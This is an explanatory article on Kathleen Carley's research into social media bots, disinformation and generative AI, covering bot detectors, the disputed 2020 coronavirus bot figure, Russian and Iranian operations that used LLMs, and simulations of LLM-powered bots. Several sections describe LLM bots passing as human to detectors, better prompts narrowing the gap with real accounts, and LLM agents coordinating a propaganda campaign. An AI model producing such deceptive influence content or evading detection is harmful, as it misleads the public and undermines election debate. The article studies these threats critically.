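# Kathleen Carley on generative AI and disinformation

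## Who is Kathleen Carley, and how does she study online manipulation?

Kathleen M. Carley is a computational social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. Much of her work concerns disinformation, which is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive. She also studies influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to change what a target group believes, discusses or does. Journalists have long asked her to explain both, and more recently to discuss generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Most of the methods she bases her answers on predate the widespread use of that software, and they have drawn criticism.

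### Post, centres and funding

Carley joined Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in 1984 as an assistant professor of sociology and information systems, according to her biography for the University of Illinois' *Frontiers Big Data Symposium*. She is now a professor in CMU's Software and Societal Systems Department, as Williams reported in October 2026 in *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism*. She directs two research centres there: CASOS, short for Computational Analysis of Social and Organizational Systems, and IDeaS, the Center for Informed Democracy & Social-cybersecurity. IDeaS began in July 2019 with $5 million from the Knight Foundation, a US philanthropy, according to CMU's *IDeaS in the News*.

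The US military also pays for some of the research. *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (2025), which Carley wrote with her former doctoral student Lynnette Ng, tests bots whose posts come from a large language model (LLM), a generative AI system trained on large amounts of text. Carley and Ng declare one grant from the US Army and three from the Office of Naval Research, and state that the views are their own and not the government's. Carley also has a business interest in the field. Her Illinois biography lists her as chief executive of Carley Technologies, also known as Netanomics. The LLM paper's footnotes link to Netanomics' website for NetMapper and ORA, the programs her group uses to analyse language and networks.

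### Social cybersecurity and BEND

Carley calls her field social cybersecurity, the study of how some people manipulate others through online networks and how to prevent it. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023) quotes her definition, which describes the field as applied computational social science. The same work compares it with ordinary cybersecurity, where an attack on "availability" usually means knocking a server offline rather than, as in social cybersecurity, stopping a person from posting.

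Bots, which are social media accounts run wholly or partly by software, are the field's best-known subject. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) bases its definition on these accounts' ability to create, distribute or collect content and to form or dissolve relationships. The definition doesn't mention malice, because an account that posts public health notices is as much a bot as one that spreads rumours. Ng and Carley distinguish the two by persona, meaning the identity, opinions and habits that an operator invents for a fake account. They use "persona" more loosely in *The dual personas of social media bots* (2025), where it covers fifteen specialised types of bot.

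Carley devised the BEND framework to describe how bots and people influence online conversations. It has sixteen manoeuvres, each starting with B, E, N or D. Half of them change who is connected to whom, and half change what people say.

| | Builds up or evokes positive feeling | Breaks down or evokes negative feeling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Back, Build, Bridge, Boost | Neutralize, Negate, Narrow, Neglect |
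| Narrative | Engage, Explain, Excite, Enhance | Dismiss, Distort, Dismay, Distract |

Bridge is a network manoeuvre in which an account connects two separate communities by repeatedly mentioning or retweeting members of both, which it can do without writing anything of its own. Distract is a narrative manoeuvre that makes another topic seem more important. *Comparison of Online Maneuvers by Authentic and Inauthentic Local News Organizations* (2023) gives an example from a "pink slime" site, a partisan or mass-produced website that poses as a local news outlet: "Rats and needles hot election issue in Rogers Park Aldermanic race".

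In that study, the researchers first collected Facebook posts that linked to local news sites, real and fake, and kept the ones about elections. NetMapper then attached 121 language cues to each post, based on features such as pronouns, icons and emotional words. On Twitter, ORA would have built the network by linking users who retweeted or answered each other or used the same hashtag. Facebook did not release such data, so the researchers linked two pages if both had shared the same news site. Finally, ORA combined the cues and the network to assign manoeuvres, often several to one post.

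The labels describe the form of a message and are a weak guide to its purpose. More than half of the posts in both groups were labeled Distract, including a genuine local outlet's round-up of the morning's headlines, because it put unrelated stories side by side. Outsiders also have trouble checking the formulas. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025), which adapted BEND to links between websites, could not compare its measures with the original ones because those are proprietary.

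### How a detector turns accounts into a count

BEND can describe any account's behaviour, but to estimate how much of a conversation is automated, Carley's group needs a bot detector, a program that uses an account's behaviour and language to estimate how likely it is to be a bot. Developers usually train one on accounts already labelled as bot or human. They turn each account into a set of numbers, which *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* sorts into three kinds: its connections, its activity and timing, and the content of its profile and posts. A learning algorithm then fits rules that separate the two groups, and the developers apply those rules to unlabelled accounts.

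Carley's best-known bot detector is BotHunter, which she and David Beskow published in 2018. It uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to an account, such as whether it posts more than a certain number of times an hour, and BotHunter combines the trees' results into a score between 0 and 1. The detector works in tiers, using more data about an account when it is available.

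To count bots, researchers must choose a cut-off score and treat every account above it as a bot. Ng and Carley use 0.7, but they note that many studies use 0.5, so an account that scores 0.6 would be classed as human in their work and as a bot in those studies. The same problem affects Botometer, a rival detector that *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) used on accounts endorsing cancer misinformation. Earlier studies had set Botometer's cut-off anywhere from 2.5 to 4 on a five-point scale. Lowering the cut-off catches more bots but also mislabels more humans. The researchers therefore repeated their calculations at every step of 0.1 across that range, so readers can see how much a result depends on the cut-off.

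### The 2020 coronavirus claim

In May 2020, NPR's Bobby Allyn reported that nearly half of the Twitter accounts spreading messages about the coronavirus were likely bots, citing researchers at CMU. His story, *Researchers* (2020), on Michigan Public's website, described Carley's study as not yet published. The supporting figure was a share of tweets, not accounts. Of more than 200 million tweets, about 45% came from accounts that behaved more like robots than people. The two shares can differ widely because a bot that tweets hundreds of times is still only one account.

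Other reports gave different figures. Carnegie Mellon University's own announcement, *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots*, reports that bots made up 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters and 62% of the top 1,000, both small and unusual groups. It does not include the "nearly half" figure. *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020) reproduces a passage in which the journalist Karen Hao put the share at 45 to 60% of accounts discussing the virus and cited Carley for a normal range of 10 to 20%. Carley herself was quoted making a more modest claim, of "up to two times as much bot activity as we'd predicted". Doubling the top of her normal range gives 40%, which is still below Hao's estimate.

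The activity looked to Carley like "a propaganda machine" and matched Russian and Chinese methods, but she said that proving who was responsible would take enormous resources.

About a dozen outlets ran the story, and the number spread without the caution. By the time of Bloomberg's *We Can't Blame Covid-19 Misinformation on Bots* (2020), it had become a claim that bots produced more than half of all coronavirus content on Twitter, which Bloomberg called "not quite true". *Who's a Bot?* (Roberts, 2020), a New York Times article, followed Darius Kazemi, an independent researcher who thought the figure seemed high. According to the copy of the article on News Sniffer, Kazemi looked for a paper with data and code and found only the press release. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, wrote that the company had "seen no evidence" for the claim. Twitter had a commercial reason to play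 down bots, but it also had account data that outside researchers did not.

### The false-positive objection

A false positive here is a person whom the detector flags as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) examined this risk in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* by running Botometer on 4,134 accounts, in two languages, that were already known to be bots or humans. They did not test BotHunter, so their results cannot establish its error rate, but the same concern applies because both programs learn from labelled examples. Detectors' accuracy depends heavily on the data used to train them, according to a summary of later research by the MIT Sloan School of Management. The pandemic kept millions of people at home and online, which may have produced a lot of human behaviour unlike the training data.

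Even a fairly accurate bot detector can overcount badly when bots are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots and a detector is right 90% of the time for both bots and humans. It flags 90 of the 100 bots, but also 10% of the 900 humans, which is another 90 accounts. The researcher then reports 180 bots, or 18% of accounts, when the true share is 10%, and half of the flagged accounts belong to people.

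If the true share of bots is *p*, this imaginary detector reports 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), so a true 20% would come out as 26%, well short of 45%. To get from 20% to 45% while still catching nine bots in ten, the detector would have to mistake about a third of humans for bots. Ordinary error at the 90% level therefore cannot by itself explain the 2020 figure. Either the bot share was unusually high or the detector was much less accurate than 90% on pandemic tweets, and Kazemi could not find out which without the data and code.

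Carley's group has addressed the objection only indirectly. Ng and Carley took their 0.7 cut-off from a 2022 study in which the group tested how much data BotHunter needs before its classification of an account stops changing. The stricter cut-off should reduce false positives. But BotHunter can classify an account consistently and still be wrong, and testing its accuracy requires accounts already known to be bots or humans. In the paper that uses the 0.7 cut-off, Ng and Carley also warn that a blanket ban on bots would catch many humans and could harm them.

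### The 2025 global comparison

"A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics", the same paper, was published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 and is the group's fullest account of what it thinks bots are like. Ng designed the work, collected the data and ran the analysis, which Carley reviewed. They pooled about 5 billion tweets from some 200 million Twitter users, gathered between 2018 and 2021 around seven events: elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*, the coronavirus, and the US campaign to end lockdowns. They used BotHunter to label every user as a bot or a human, then compared the language, stated identities and contacts of bots and humans.

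On average, about 20% of users were classified as bots, with a peak of 43% for the US elections. In a 2025 summary for the IDeaS Center, Ng suggests treating 20% as a baseline and watching for manipulation when an event's share of bots rises above it. If no event exceeded 43%, then the share for the coronavirus conversation, measured over two years, was below the 45% reported in May 2020. The longer period may explain some of the gap, as bot activity could have been heavier in the early months.

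On average across all events, bots used more hashtags and mentions, swore more and retweeted more. Humans posted more images and video and replied far more often, averaging 3.31 on the paper's measure of replies against 0.67 for bots. Bots' posts also fit the identities they claimed. Among accounts that described themselves in family terms ("son", for instance), bots used family words nearly five times as often as humans did. In a sample of the busiest accounts from the Asian elections, the bots' contacts formed a star, with many accounts around one centre, while the humans' contacts spread outward in tiers. About 90% of the accounts that a typical bot interacted with were human, which Ng and Carley read as a possible attempt to influence people.

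Some of these differences are tiny. Bots averaged 0.71 first-person pronouns on the paper's measure and humans 0.73, a gap that is statistically significant mainly because the sample is so large. Other differences are partly circular. The CMU team has said that it considers how often an account tweets when deciding whether it is a bot, so a finding that bots tweet more often partly follows from the labelling. The paper's comparison covers seven events, but nearly all of the users came from the coronavirus collection. The authors estimate that, at X's 2025 prices, collecting the tweets again would cost $25 million and take 416 years, so nobody is likely to repeat the study soon.

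All of the tweets date from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Ng and Carley note that BotHunter classed about 20% of users as bots in data from 2023 to 2025 as well, and they take this as a sign that detectors still work. They may be right, but a detector that kept catching the older kind of bot while missing a newer kind could also produce the same 20%.

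## What does Carley say generative AI changes?

Since early 2024 Carley has said that generative AI makes it easy to produce false stories and invented people, and that the danger comes from combining it with bots. She has said much less about whether this material changes beliefs or votes. Several of the strongest claims printed alongside hers come from a co-author, a reporter or a press office.

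### Statements from 2023 and 2024

Carnegie Mellon University's press list for the IDeaS center includes five interviews with Carley from 2023. Three were about Twitter and one was about falsehoods in the Israel conflict. The fifth, in May, was for a Quanta Magazine article called "Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't", whose headline refers to a weakness of the software rather than its use by propagandists.

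By February 2024 reporters were asking Carley about elections. In Scientific American's *How AI Bots Could Sabotage 2024 Elections around the World* (2024), the reporter Charlotte Hu explained that older bots repeated messages a person or program had written for them, often in clumsy grammar, whereas LLMs let bots produce text that sounds human. Carley said that generative AI alone is no more dangerous than bots, and that the problem is the combination, "bots plus generative AI." She added that much disinformation comes from a few main websites that link to each other and whose content LLMs generate. The article gives no figures from her for either point. She also described "an arms race" in which each new way of detecting AI content leads its makers to improve it. She said her team's detection programs were imperfect and would have to be completely redone for each new platform, because people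 write differently on X and Facebook.

Two days later, Carnegie Mellon University (2024) announced a guide for voters that Carley had written with colleagues. In the announcement, she said that democracy relies on debate among voters who may disagree but know the facts. She argued that generative AI makes it easy to derail that debate by creating "fictions, fictitious voters" and by making real people appear to say things they never said. Two bolder claims in the announcement came from others. The university's press office wrote that AI could deceive voters at an "unprecedented magnitude and scale", and her co-author Alex John London, an ethicist, said that the harms could "ultimately sway the results of elections".

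Carley was a guest on Carnegie Mellon University's podcast about deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. The producers' advertisement for the episode, on the page for the university's *The Responsible Voter's Guide to GenAI and Political Campaigning*, raises the question of whether deepfakes could influence the coming elections. Because the question comes from the producers, it is not evidence of Carley's own view.

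Carley's interviews from the last weeks of the 2024 US campaign appeared under headlines that didn't mention AI. The Associated Press wrote about Donald Trump's false claims of fraud by overseas voters, Reuters about Elon Musk and X, and The Atlantic about Mark Zuckerberg.

### The Murrysville talk

Carley gave a fuller public account in October 2025 to the American Association of University Women's chapter in Murrysville, near Pittsburgh. Varine (2025) reported in *CMU expert on AI* that she began with everyday uses of AI, such as filtering email and checking spelling, and said that AI also plays a pivotal role in creating and spreading disinformation.

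She told the audience her group's studies had found that people have difficulty recognising a bot's posts, "especially if it's saying something you agree with". Part of this difficulty lies with readers and doesn't depend on AI writing the post. A crude bot that repeats a slogan may go unnoticed among people who like the slogan. Her warning about echo chambers, groups that hear almost nothing except their own views, doesn't depend on AI-written posts either. Bots can create echo chambers by reinforcing what people already believe, and platforms' algorithms add to the problem by showing users more of whatever keeps them clicking, accurate or not.

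One of her examples came from Crimea during the Russian invasion of 2014. A group of young men there were posting soft-core pornography, she said, and a Russian bot recommended them to one another until they all followed each other. The bot then switched to talking about the war and where they could find weapons to fight with the Russians. According to Varine's account of the talk, the men gradually radicalised and took up arms.

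The 2014 example shows what bots could already do without an LLM. The bot's first step, introducing the men to one another, took hardly any writing. An LLM might have helped with the second step by holding a separate conversation with each man, but Carley did not claim this.

She described detection as a back-and-forth much like the arms race of 2024. Fakers get better at making posts, images and video, detectors improve, and "then they step their game up again". But she said AI is like any other tool and "can be used for good or bad".

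A year later, Williams quoted Carley explaining how pink slime sites exploit trust in local newspapers. She said the sites had "a potential for a disproportionate effect" on people's attitudes and beliefs. The press office, not Carley, remarked in the article that AI now makes more of the sites' stories look human-written.

### Scale, believability and effect

These statements contain three claims that need different evidence. Carley is firmest about scale, meaning that AI lets people make more false content at lower cost. She says that AI makes fabrication easy and that LLMs already fill whole websites. On believability, she says that fakes keep improving and that people struggle to spot bots, but she does not compare AI's writing with a competent human's. She is most cautious about effect, meaning a change in what people believe or how they vote. In her 2026 remark about attitudes, she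 speaks only of "potential", and her 2024 statement is about derailing debate, which could happen without changing any votes.

### More content: the DCWeekly study

The best test of the claim about scale comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as a US news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything the site had posted. They took the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared those posted before its operators adopted AI with those posted after.

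Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied stories word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. After that date, they had an LLM rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators did not delete some of the model's notes. One article included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and other notes repeated instructions to favour Republicans or to take a cynical tone about NATO. The operators also had AI score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

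The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. They acknowledge that something else inside the operation, such as staffing, could have changed at the same time.

Faster writing is probably only part of the explanation, because copying and pasting already took little effort. Copying required articles that already had the right slant, which only a few partisan sites supplied. With an LLM, the operators could add the slant to an ordinary news story themselves, or translate one from Russian.

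Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure of this is weaker than it looks. They had a program estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article devoted to topic *i*. An article entirely about guns scores 0, while one split evenly between guns and Ukraine scores 0.69 if the logarithm is natural. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55%, though the paper calls this "almost twice". More importantly, the score measures how mixed individual articles were, so a site could publish single-topic articles on all 28 subjects and still average 0. Two other findings are better evidence of breadth. The operators drew on a wider set of sources, and coverage of guns and crime grew even after the researchers adjusted for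 stories about Ukraine and Israel.

More recent cases also support Carley's point about scale. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research firm Graphika, found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, described a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Anthropic's Claude to mass-produce articles. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, so AI now helps with planning as well as writing.

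### Is the content more believable?

Wack and colleagues tested this too. They picked ten DCWeekly articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed them to US adults in a survey with 880 usable responses. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main point and how credible they found the website. The design largely follows an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024).

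Both sets of articles clearly raised agreement. The older, copied ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the site's credibility barely changed. AI therefore gave this operation more articles of about the same quality. The survey covered only one topic and twenty articles, and its participants had agreed to read what they were given, while few people who scroll past a link would read the article.

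How much AI improves believability depends on what it replaces. DCWeekly's operators had been copying articles by professional writers, so AI could do little to make their text more believable. Someone running bots that post broken English has much more to gain. Golbeck, in the University of Maryland's *AI-Generated Misinformation Is Everywhere*, observed this difference in the 2024 US election. People mistook few of the popular AI images and videos for reality, but tools like ChatGPT made bots sound "much more human" and let them hold realistic conversations. That fits Carley's point about bots plus generative AI better than fears of a perfect deepfake.

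AI can also make an invented person look real. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian network had seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, while the Russian one ran a fake Latin American think tank with help from people who did not know whom they were working for. These closely resemble Carley's "fictitious voters". A hundred articles is a tiny fraction of DCWeekly's output, so the operators evidently relied more on the supposed authors' apparent standing than on volume.

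### Has generative AI changed elections?

Simon and Altay (2025) make the main case for scepticism in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that the outsized effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and they think politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more than AI.

Much of their argument is that persuasion in general is hard, even with a lot of money. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a review of 40 field experiments in which campaigning had an average effect of zero on real voters' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable US voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If professional campaigns achieve so little, cheaper propaganda may not achieve much either. Simon and Altay also cite a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants, which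 found that people are good at spotting false news and tend to be too suspicious of true news. This doesn't contradict what Carley said in Murrysville, because a reader can reject a false story without noticing that a bot posted it.

The available counts are consistent with this. Government Technology, a US trade magazine, cites researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain who examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023. They found AI interference in 19 and no clear sign that results differed from polling forecasts. This comparison would detect a last-minute upset but not the effect of propaganda that had influenced voters for months, since the polls would already reflect it.

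In the same Scientific American article that quoted Carley, Zeve Sanderson of New York University said the effect of AI content may not be large. He said the biggest effect may be "the fear of it", which erodes trust in information generally.

The sceptics' evidence has limits. Most of the experiments concern open political advertising, not covert campaigns, and an average effect near zero is compatible with one big enough to decide a very close race. Simon and Altay draw on elections from 2023 and 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since then. Even so, nobody has shown that AI propaganda changed a national result. In an October 2026 article, DiResta accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

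The best answer to the sceptics is that votes may be the wrong measure. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, made this argument to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They followed eleven false stories that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had spread about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy buying luxuries. Each story had a word, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", that people had almost never used in posts about him before. They counted the posts on X that contained both his name and the word to measure how much of the conversation about him each story took up. The average was about 8% in the week after a story appeared. Linvill argues that this can matter without changing anyone's mind, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe.

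This is close to what Carley warned about in 2024, that fictions could derail a debate. But a word count also includes people who are mocking or debunking the story, and the researchers chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than most. They also didn't compare campaigns with and without AI. In DCWeekly's case, AI's part was indirect. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper when it published an invented story, such as the one about Zelenskyy's yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media, but nobody knows how many would have done so if the site had kept using copied articles.

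AI can also spread a false story by answering questions about it. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to Jessica Brandt in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. She argues that chatbots can give a falsehood more credibility than any social media post. This is one case, with no measure of how many voters were misled. But someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate wants an answer, unlike someone who happens to see an ad, so the advertising experiments are a poor guide to how much chatbots' false answers could matter.

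## What has her own research found about AI bots and fake local news?

Carley and Ng built a simulated population of LLM-powered bots in 2025 to see how convincing "bots plus generative AI" could be. The bots' word choice clearly differed from that of real accounts, yet an existing detector classified many of them as human. In a separate study with Christine Lepird, they tracked the funding of fake local news on Facebook. That study shows who paid and roughly whom the ads reached, but not whether AI wrote the articles or whether anyone voted differently.

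### An invented song contest

In Ng and Carley's bot experiment, the accounts argue about the result of AuraSight, a fictitious song contest. The winner, Oliver, sings for a country he doesn't come from, which divides his fans and critics. Ng and Carley wrote 169 personas by hand, each with a community, a stance towards Oliver, storylines to promote and a range for how often to post, retweet and reply. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then generated more personas from these. The final simulation had 45,745 accounts and 77,037 tweets.

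The LLM wrote the tweets, but a simulator called SynSM decided who interacted with whom, using preferential attachment. In network science this usually means that new links tend to go to accounts that already have many. If account *i* has *kᵢ* links, its chance of getting the next one is

*P*(*i*) = *kᵢ* / Σ *kⱼ*

where the sum covers all accounts. SynSM's version is simpler. Each account has a set number of preferred partners, who share its community or its storylines.

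The resulting network was star-shaped with distinct clusters, much like a real bot's contacts in the group's global comparison. We can learn little about LLMs from this, because the LLM didn't choose anyone's contacts. When Ng and Carley loosened the rule, so that 30% of interactions went to a community's leader and 10% to random accounts, the network looked more like a real one, although its measurements still differed.

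### How the bots' language differed

Ng and Carley compared the tweets with those of the real bots and humans in their global dataset. The figures are averages per post, except for reading difficulty, which is a score. The last column gives the result closest to real bots after they improved the LLM's instructions.

| | Real bots | Humans | LLM-powered bots, basic instructions | LLM-powered bots, better instructions |
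| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person pronouns | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.38 | not tested |
| Hashtags | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1.93 | not tested |
| Negative words | 1.56 | 1.59 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Positive words | 2.88 | 3.10 | 0.003 | 0.53 |
| Expletives | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Abusive terms | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Reading difficulty | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With basic instructions, the LLM-powered bots used about twice as many first-person pronouns as real accounts and more than three times as many hashtags, but almost no emotional words. Ng and Carley attribute the lack of insults and swearing to the model's safety training, and suggest that the extra hashtags may come from the instructions they gave the bots. They don't explain why a singer's fans would use almost no positive words. Subject matter may account for some of the differences, since none of the events in the global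 dataset was a song contest.

Real bots and humans are similar on most of these measures, and the LLM-powered bots differ greatly from both. An older detector learns the small differences between real bots and humans, so it can easily misjudge an account that resembles neither. Ng and Carley tried Tiny-BotBuster, a detector from their own group that had been about 90% accurate in earlier use. It gave the simulated bots an average score of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.43.

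On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread that wide means that most of the scores were near one end or the other. The detector evidently scored some of the accounts as clear bots and a larger number as clear humans. With an average of 0.36, at most 51% of the accounts can have reached 0.7, the cut-off that Ng and Carley use for BotHunter. Every account was a bot, so that cut-off would have missed at least 48% of them.

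A new detector trained on examples of these bots could learn from the same oddities and flag accounts that use many hashtags and hardly any emotional words. This would work only until operators wrote better instructions, which Ng and Carley tried doing next.

### How far better instructions helped

They tested three kinds of addition to the instructions: general guidance on tone, sample posts and numerical targets. Reading difficulty and the use of abusive terms came close to the levels in real bots' posts. Negative words rose from 0.01 to at most 0.58 per post, which closed 37% of the gap with real bots. For positive words and expletives, the best attempt closed less than a fifth of the gap.

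Ng and Carley conclude that with well-designed prompts, LLM-powered bots can "closely resemble" real bots and even humans. Their results support this for two of the five features they tried to improve. Elsewhere in the paper they write that realism may be possible, which fits the evidence better. They also adjusted the features separately, but a convincing account has to get all of them right at once. Even a bot that matched the average on every feature could sound unnatural, for example if it matched the average for abuse by putting the same insult in every tenth post.

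But the experiment probably understates what a determined operator could do. Ng and Carley used one small model, which OpenAI has since replaced, and set it to produce its most predictable wording. A newer model would probably follow the same instructions more closely, and an operator could spend weeks refining them.

They also had no human judges, which they list as future work. A program that counts words can detect a shortage of emotional language across thousands of tweets, but someone reading a single reply has much less evidence.

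### Can people spot them?

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame had already tested whether people could identify AI bots, using models that are now several generations old. They had 36 people and 30 bots discuss politics on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 wrote the bots' posts. The human participants knew that bots were present, but they were wrong about which accounts were bots 58% of the time, according to the university's *AI Among Us* (2024). The choice of model made little difference.

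*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which 1,095 new participants saw threads from the first experiment. They were right 42% of the time, the same rate as the original participants.

Both groups did worse than chance, and the study's design may explain why. The researchers also gave the human participants personas, written in the same way as the bots' instructions. People playing a scripted character probably sound more like bots than they normally would, so in everyday use people may be wrong less than 58% of the time.

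Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, avoided this problem by using real Reddit conversations. They showed each one beside an AI-written version and asked 203 people which was human. Participants picked the AI version as the human one 39% of the time overall, with rates of 34% for GPT-4o and 44% for Llama 3. The most accurate participants relied mostly on style. They noticed that the AI conversations were too polite and formal and had little slang or profanity, which fits the missing expletives in Ng and Carley's data.

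These results support Carley's remark in Murrysville that people struggle to recognise a bot's posts. They also suggest that Ng and Carley's choice of model matters, because an operator can pick the one that sounds least like a corporate assistant.

### Bots that organise themselves

SynSM set the bots' contacts in the CMU experiment, but in a simulation at the University of Southern California (USC), LLM agents chose whose posts to share. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation, which placed 50 agents on an imitation of X. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users.

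When the ten campaigners knew only their goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. The figure rose to 96% when they also knew who their teammates were. It was 94% when they held regular strategy sessions as well, so on this measure planning had no benefit beyond that of knowing the team. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the researchers later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that such campaigns are "already technically possible".

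It is less clear whether the agents learned to coordinate on their own. Orlando and colleagues write in the main text that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in the appendix they describe the version with named teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the rise from 82% to 96% may therefore come from the agents following instructions. The 40 ordinary users were also LLM agents running on the same model, so how quickly they adopted the hashtag is weak evidence of how people would behave.

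### Who pays for fake local news?

Pink slime sites depend less on bots than on advertising. Carley chaired the committee for Lepird's doctoral thesis on these sites, *Digital Pink Slime* (2024). For *Trends of Pink Slime Journalism Advertisement Expenditure and Spread on Facebook* (2025), Lepird, Ng and Carley searched Facebook's public archive of political ads for five organisations that run such sites. They found 14,581 ads from 310 Facebook pages, linking to 383 web domains, most of them pink slime sites. Three of the organisations had bought ads: Courier and American Independent, which lean left, and Metric Media, which leans right and owns most of the sites.

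The organisations spent about $10.7 million between 2018 and 2024, three-quarters of it in 2024. Lepird and colleagues also counted how often Facebook pages linked to the sites without paying for promotion. The table shows election years only.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courier, ads | $910,000 | none found | $6,910,000 |
| Metric Media, ads | $209,000 | $400,000 | $977,000 |
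| American Independent, ads | none found | $332,000 | $65,000 |
| All three, ads | $1,119,000 | $732,000 | $7,952,000 |
| Metric Media, page posts | 392,849 | 213,249 | 4,735 (to August) |

Courier accounts for 87% of the 2024 spending. Without it, spending still rises at each election, from $209,000 to $732,000 to just over $1 million, but much less sharply than the overall total.

CMU's 2022 figure is probably far too low. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put that year's spending on Facebook and Instagram at about $3.94 million by late October, as Alba (2022) reported in *Meta is making millions off political ads from fake 'pink slime' newsrooms*. The figures probably differ partly because the two teams looked for different advertisers. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2022) covers four networks and describes an abortion ad from the Main Street Sentinel,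 which is not on the CMU team's list of advertisers. Spending in 2024 was roughly double NewsGuard's 2022 figure and eleven times CMU's.

### Whom the ads reached

The money went mainly to closely fought states. The organisations tended to spend more where the 2020 presidential result was narrower, with a correlation of −0.52 between margin of victory and spending in both 2022 and 2024. The researchers found no significant link with a state's wealth, education or median age. Courier fits this pattern, having concentrated its 2024 spending in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Michigan, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Courier Newsroom spent big on a Meta ad blitz in October*.

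Women made up 70% of American Independent's audience and 57% of Courier's, while Metric Media reached slightly more men than women. More than half of Metric Media's audience was 55 or older. Lepird and colleagues attribute these differences to the organisations' targeting, but Facebook's system also influences who sees an ad.

Many of the ads used a template. In 2022, one headline about inflation under President Biden gave Arizona's figure in one version and Michigan's in another. Between elections, the ads shifted to court rulings, often with no obvious partisan angle. The researchers suspect this helped the pages pass as neutral local news until the next campaign.

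Facebook showed the ads 106 million times in 2020 and 328 million times in 2024. One person may account for dozens of those views. Spending grew sevenfold over the same period while views tripled, so each view cost more than twice as much in 2024.

### More ads, fewer posts

Ad spending could rise while ordinary posts fell because the two reach different people. Ordinary posts are free but mostly reach a page's existing followers, and an obscure local news site has few. With ads, the site can pay to reach chosen groups of strangers in a swing state. Lepird and colleagues infer that Metric Media made a business decision to switch from posts to ads.

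Metric Media's figures fit that explanation. Its ad spending more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, while its page posts almost disappeared. The post data stop in August 2024, when Facebook's owner, Meta, closed the tool that supplied them, but four more months at the same rate would have brought the total to only about 7,100. Courier, by contrast, bought most of the ads in 2024 while its pages were still posting at a moderate rate. The overall pattern therefore combines Metric Media's drop in free posts with Courier's surge in advertising.

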